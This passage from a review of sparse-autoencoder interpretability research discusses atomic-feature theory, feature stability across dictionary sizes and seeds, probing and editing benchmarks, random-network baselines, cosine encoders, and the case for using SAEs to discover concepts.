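*A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions*, a paper for the 2026 ICML conference, and *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) offer a more hopeful view. The theory assumes that every activation vector is a sum of at most $K$ directions from one fixed dictionary of "atomic" features, and that these directions are distinct enough for each sparse code to be unique. If the inputs are varied enough, any smaller dictionary that reproduces every vector exactly must use at least $2K$ features on some input.

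Real SAEs are usually too small to contain every atom, and they only approximate the activations. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg prove that such an SAE still recovers the most common atoms under further assumptions, including that any feature can occur without any other. They give the analogy of a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents one word for both. Describing a tree on its own would then take a second word meaning "no sidewalk", so separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" work better.

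The theory predicts that the common features of a small SAE should also appear in all larger ones. The test used SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features, trained on two models that turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-feature SAEs had a match in each of the five larger sizes. When a match required similar activity instead of similar directions, 60% to 66% of the features had one. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions, while principal components shared at most 15%, and usually about 1%.

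They also found that absorption can reverse as SAEs get larger. A feature for the prefix "a" became less accurate in medium-sized SAEs, where features for "ab", "ap" and so on took over some of its cases. Its accuracy recovered in the largest SAEs. The drop disappeared when they allowed the smaller SAEs as many active features as the largest, which supports Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's claim that setting L0 too low can damage features.

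These results are compatible with the seed experiments. Seventy percent of 4,096 is about 2,900 features, or 2% of the largest dictionary, so most of the rest could still change from run to run. Gerasimov and colleagues found that frequent features are more likely to recur, as did Peng, Kleinberg and Garg. A common core with a changeable remainder would explain this, but the core might not be atomic, because a common mixture could recur too. The theory also needs testing on the layers of models that generate text.

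### Do better scores make features more useful?

Karvonen and colleagues designed SAEBench partly because many researchers were judging SAEs only by the trade-off between sparsity and faithfulness. They found that improving this trade-off did not reliably improve performance on practical tasks. Matryoshka SAEs, for example, reconstructed activations slightly less well than other types but were much better at separating concepts. Task scores are also indirect evidence because, as *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) points out, nobody knows a language model's true features.

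One such task is probing, in which researchers train a simple classifier to detect a concept from a model's activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) compared classifiers trained on SAE features with classifiers trained directly on the activations of Gemma-2-9B. It used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. The SAE features gave no overall advantage, even when examples were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled.

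An SAE computes its features from the activation vector, so they can't contain any information that the vector doesn't. They could still have made the existing information easier to learn from, especially with few examples, but the experiment is evidence against this. The experiment doesn't show whether individual features are easy to understand, because a classifier can be accurate using thousands of uninterpretable numbers.

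None of the three demands requires that changing a feature has the effect its description implies. *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (2024) was an early test of whether it does. Chaudhary and Geiger adapted RAVEL to 40 cities whose country and continent GPT-2 could name correctly, and trained a mask to change one fact but not the other. They applied the same procedure to neurons and to directions learned with supervision for this task. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when changing the country at layer 1.

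| Features | Country | Continent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 96 | 46 | 71 |
| TopK SAE | 95 | 51 | 73 |
| End-to-end SAE | 84 | 24 | 54 |
| End-to-end SAE with later layers | 86 | 33 | 59 |
| ReLU SAE | 49 | 36 | 43 |
| Supervised directions | 94 | 93 | 94 |

The supervised directions show that the two facts can be separated in this layer. The best SAE only matched the neurons' score, which probably reflects little separation because the mask replaced 89% of the neurons. Replacing that many would also change the continent unless both cities were on the same one.

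Braun and colleagues' two end-to-end SAEs did worse than the neurons, so a better trade-off between sparsity and faithfulness did not give better control over these facts. But poor reconstruction may explain some of the low scores, since GPT-2 output the right country only 56% of the time with the ReLU SAE's reconstruction and no edit. These were early SAEs on a small model, so the table is weak evidence of what current ones can do.

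### Plausible features from an untrained network

Faithfulness, sparsity and orthogonality also don't measure whether a person can understand the features. Researchers usually check this by having language models write and score descriptions of the features, which is much cheaper than studies with people, such as the Explanation Neural Network's tests on gulls and cancer cells. But these automatic scores can be high even when there is nothing to explain.

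Heap and colleagues showed this in 2025 by training SAEs on language models with random weights. The features still received plausible descriptions. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the test on a randomly initialised GPT-2 and again found features with high description scores. Even an untrained network turns different tokens into different activation vectors, so a feature can track a word or a group of similar words.

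Stability did distinguish the two networks. Many features recurred across seeds in SAEs for the trained GPT-2, but very few did in SAEs for the random one. A researcher who relied only on the descriptions could have mistaken the random network's features for something GPT-2 had learned.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) randomised the SAE instead of the language model. It compared ordinary SAEs with versions whose feature directions or encoder weights stayed at or near their random starting values. The partly random versions came close to the fully trained SAEs on interpretability, probing and editing. Good scores on such tests are therefore weak evidence that training has found the network's own features, unless the SAE scores clearly higher than a partly random version.

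### Equal faithfulness, different concepts

Two SAEs can also have nearly the same faithfulness, sparsity and interpretability scores but learn mostly different features. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, produced such a pair by changing how the encoder measures features in the activation vector. An ordinary encoder takes a dot product, so doubling the vector's length doubles the result (apart from the offset), even though the vector's direction is unchanged. Most current language models rescale the activation vector before each block, so its length has little effect on later layers.

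Their encoder scores feature $i$ by

$$e^{b}\,\|x\|^{a}\cos(x, w_i) + b_i$$

where $w_i$ holds the feature's encoder weights, $x$ is the activation vector minus the decoder's offset, and $a$, $b$ and $b_i$ are learned. With $a = 1$ this is an ordinary dot product, apart from the scale and offset, and with $a = 0$ only the direction of $x$ matters. Training settled on an $a$ of about 0.26 when all features shared one value. When each feature had its own, the average was 0.08 and none exceeded 0.5.

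The following results are for layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, with 65,536 features and an average of 80 active per token. For the last row, Naihin and Stambler trained single-feature classifiers on eight datasets.

| | Ordinary encoder | Cosine encoder, separate $a$ for each feature |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 77.0% | 77.1% |
| Features judged interpretable | 20.1% | 19.2% |
| Accuracy with the best single feature | 66.7% | 81.3% |

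The cosine encoder was much more likely than the ordinary SAE to have a single feature that matched a concept people already use, such as a particular language. When Naihin and Stambler restricted the comparison to the roughly 8,700 features that both SAEs had learned, the cosine encoder's lead shrank to two percentage points, so most of the gain came from features the ordinary SAE lacked. The features that only the ordinary SAE had learned were active mainly on tokens with long activation vectors.

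Naihin and Stambler also tested deleting the features related to a concept. As they deleted more of them, the side effects on the model's output grew about a hundredfold with the ordinary SAE but stayed small with the cosine SAE.

Ordinary features, however, were better at detecting sentiment, and the gain on Gemma-2-2B was only 3.4 points. The advantage disappeared in the deep layers of three models that use a different kind of normalisation.

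One figure also casts doubt on how equal the faithfulness was. On the quarter of tokens with the longest activation vectors, the ordinary SAE's reconstructions were reportedly 9.5 times as long as the originals. Errors that large on a quarter of the data should push the overall variance explained far below zero, but it was reported as 77%. The two figures may come from different tokens or calculations.

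### Finding concepts nobody specified

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind gave SAE research a lower priority because of the poor results on probing and similar tasks. Peng, Movva and colleagues reply in a position paper that these tasks don't suit the method, because they all begin with a concept the researcher has already chosen, whereas SAEs are most useful for discovering unknown concepts.

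Their reply covers three sets of negative results. The first is Kantamneni and colleagues' probing study. The second is a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues, who tried to detect 500 chosen concepts and steer a model towards them. Simple classifiers and prompts detected the concepts better than an SAE did, and prompting and fine-tuning steered the model better. The third is a 2024 attempt by Farrell and colleagues to make a model forget dangerous biological knowledge. The same reply could apply to the test on cities, since Chaudhary and Geiger also chose the concepts in advance.

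A classifier can't be trained to detect a concept that nobody has thought of, but an SAE can suggest candidates. For example, researchers have used SAEs to look for concepts in news headlines that predict how many people will click, and for concepts a language model represents while it adds numbers or completes a poem. Peng, Movva and colleagues don't claim that SAEs are useless for known concepts, and they mention some newer, more positive results with those.

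The argument leaves out seed dependence and the random baselines, but these matter less for some kinds of discovery. An unstable dictionary gives an incomplete list of concepts, which researchers can extend by training more SAEs. A concept that predicts clicks on new headlines is useful even if another seed would have missed it. A claim about how the language model works needs stronger evidence, such as a successful intervention test.
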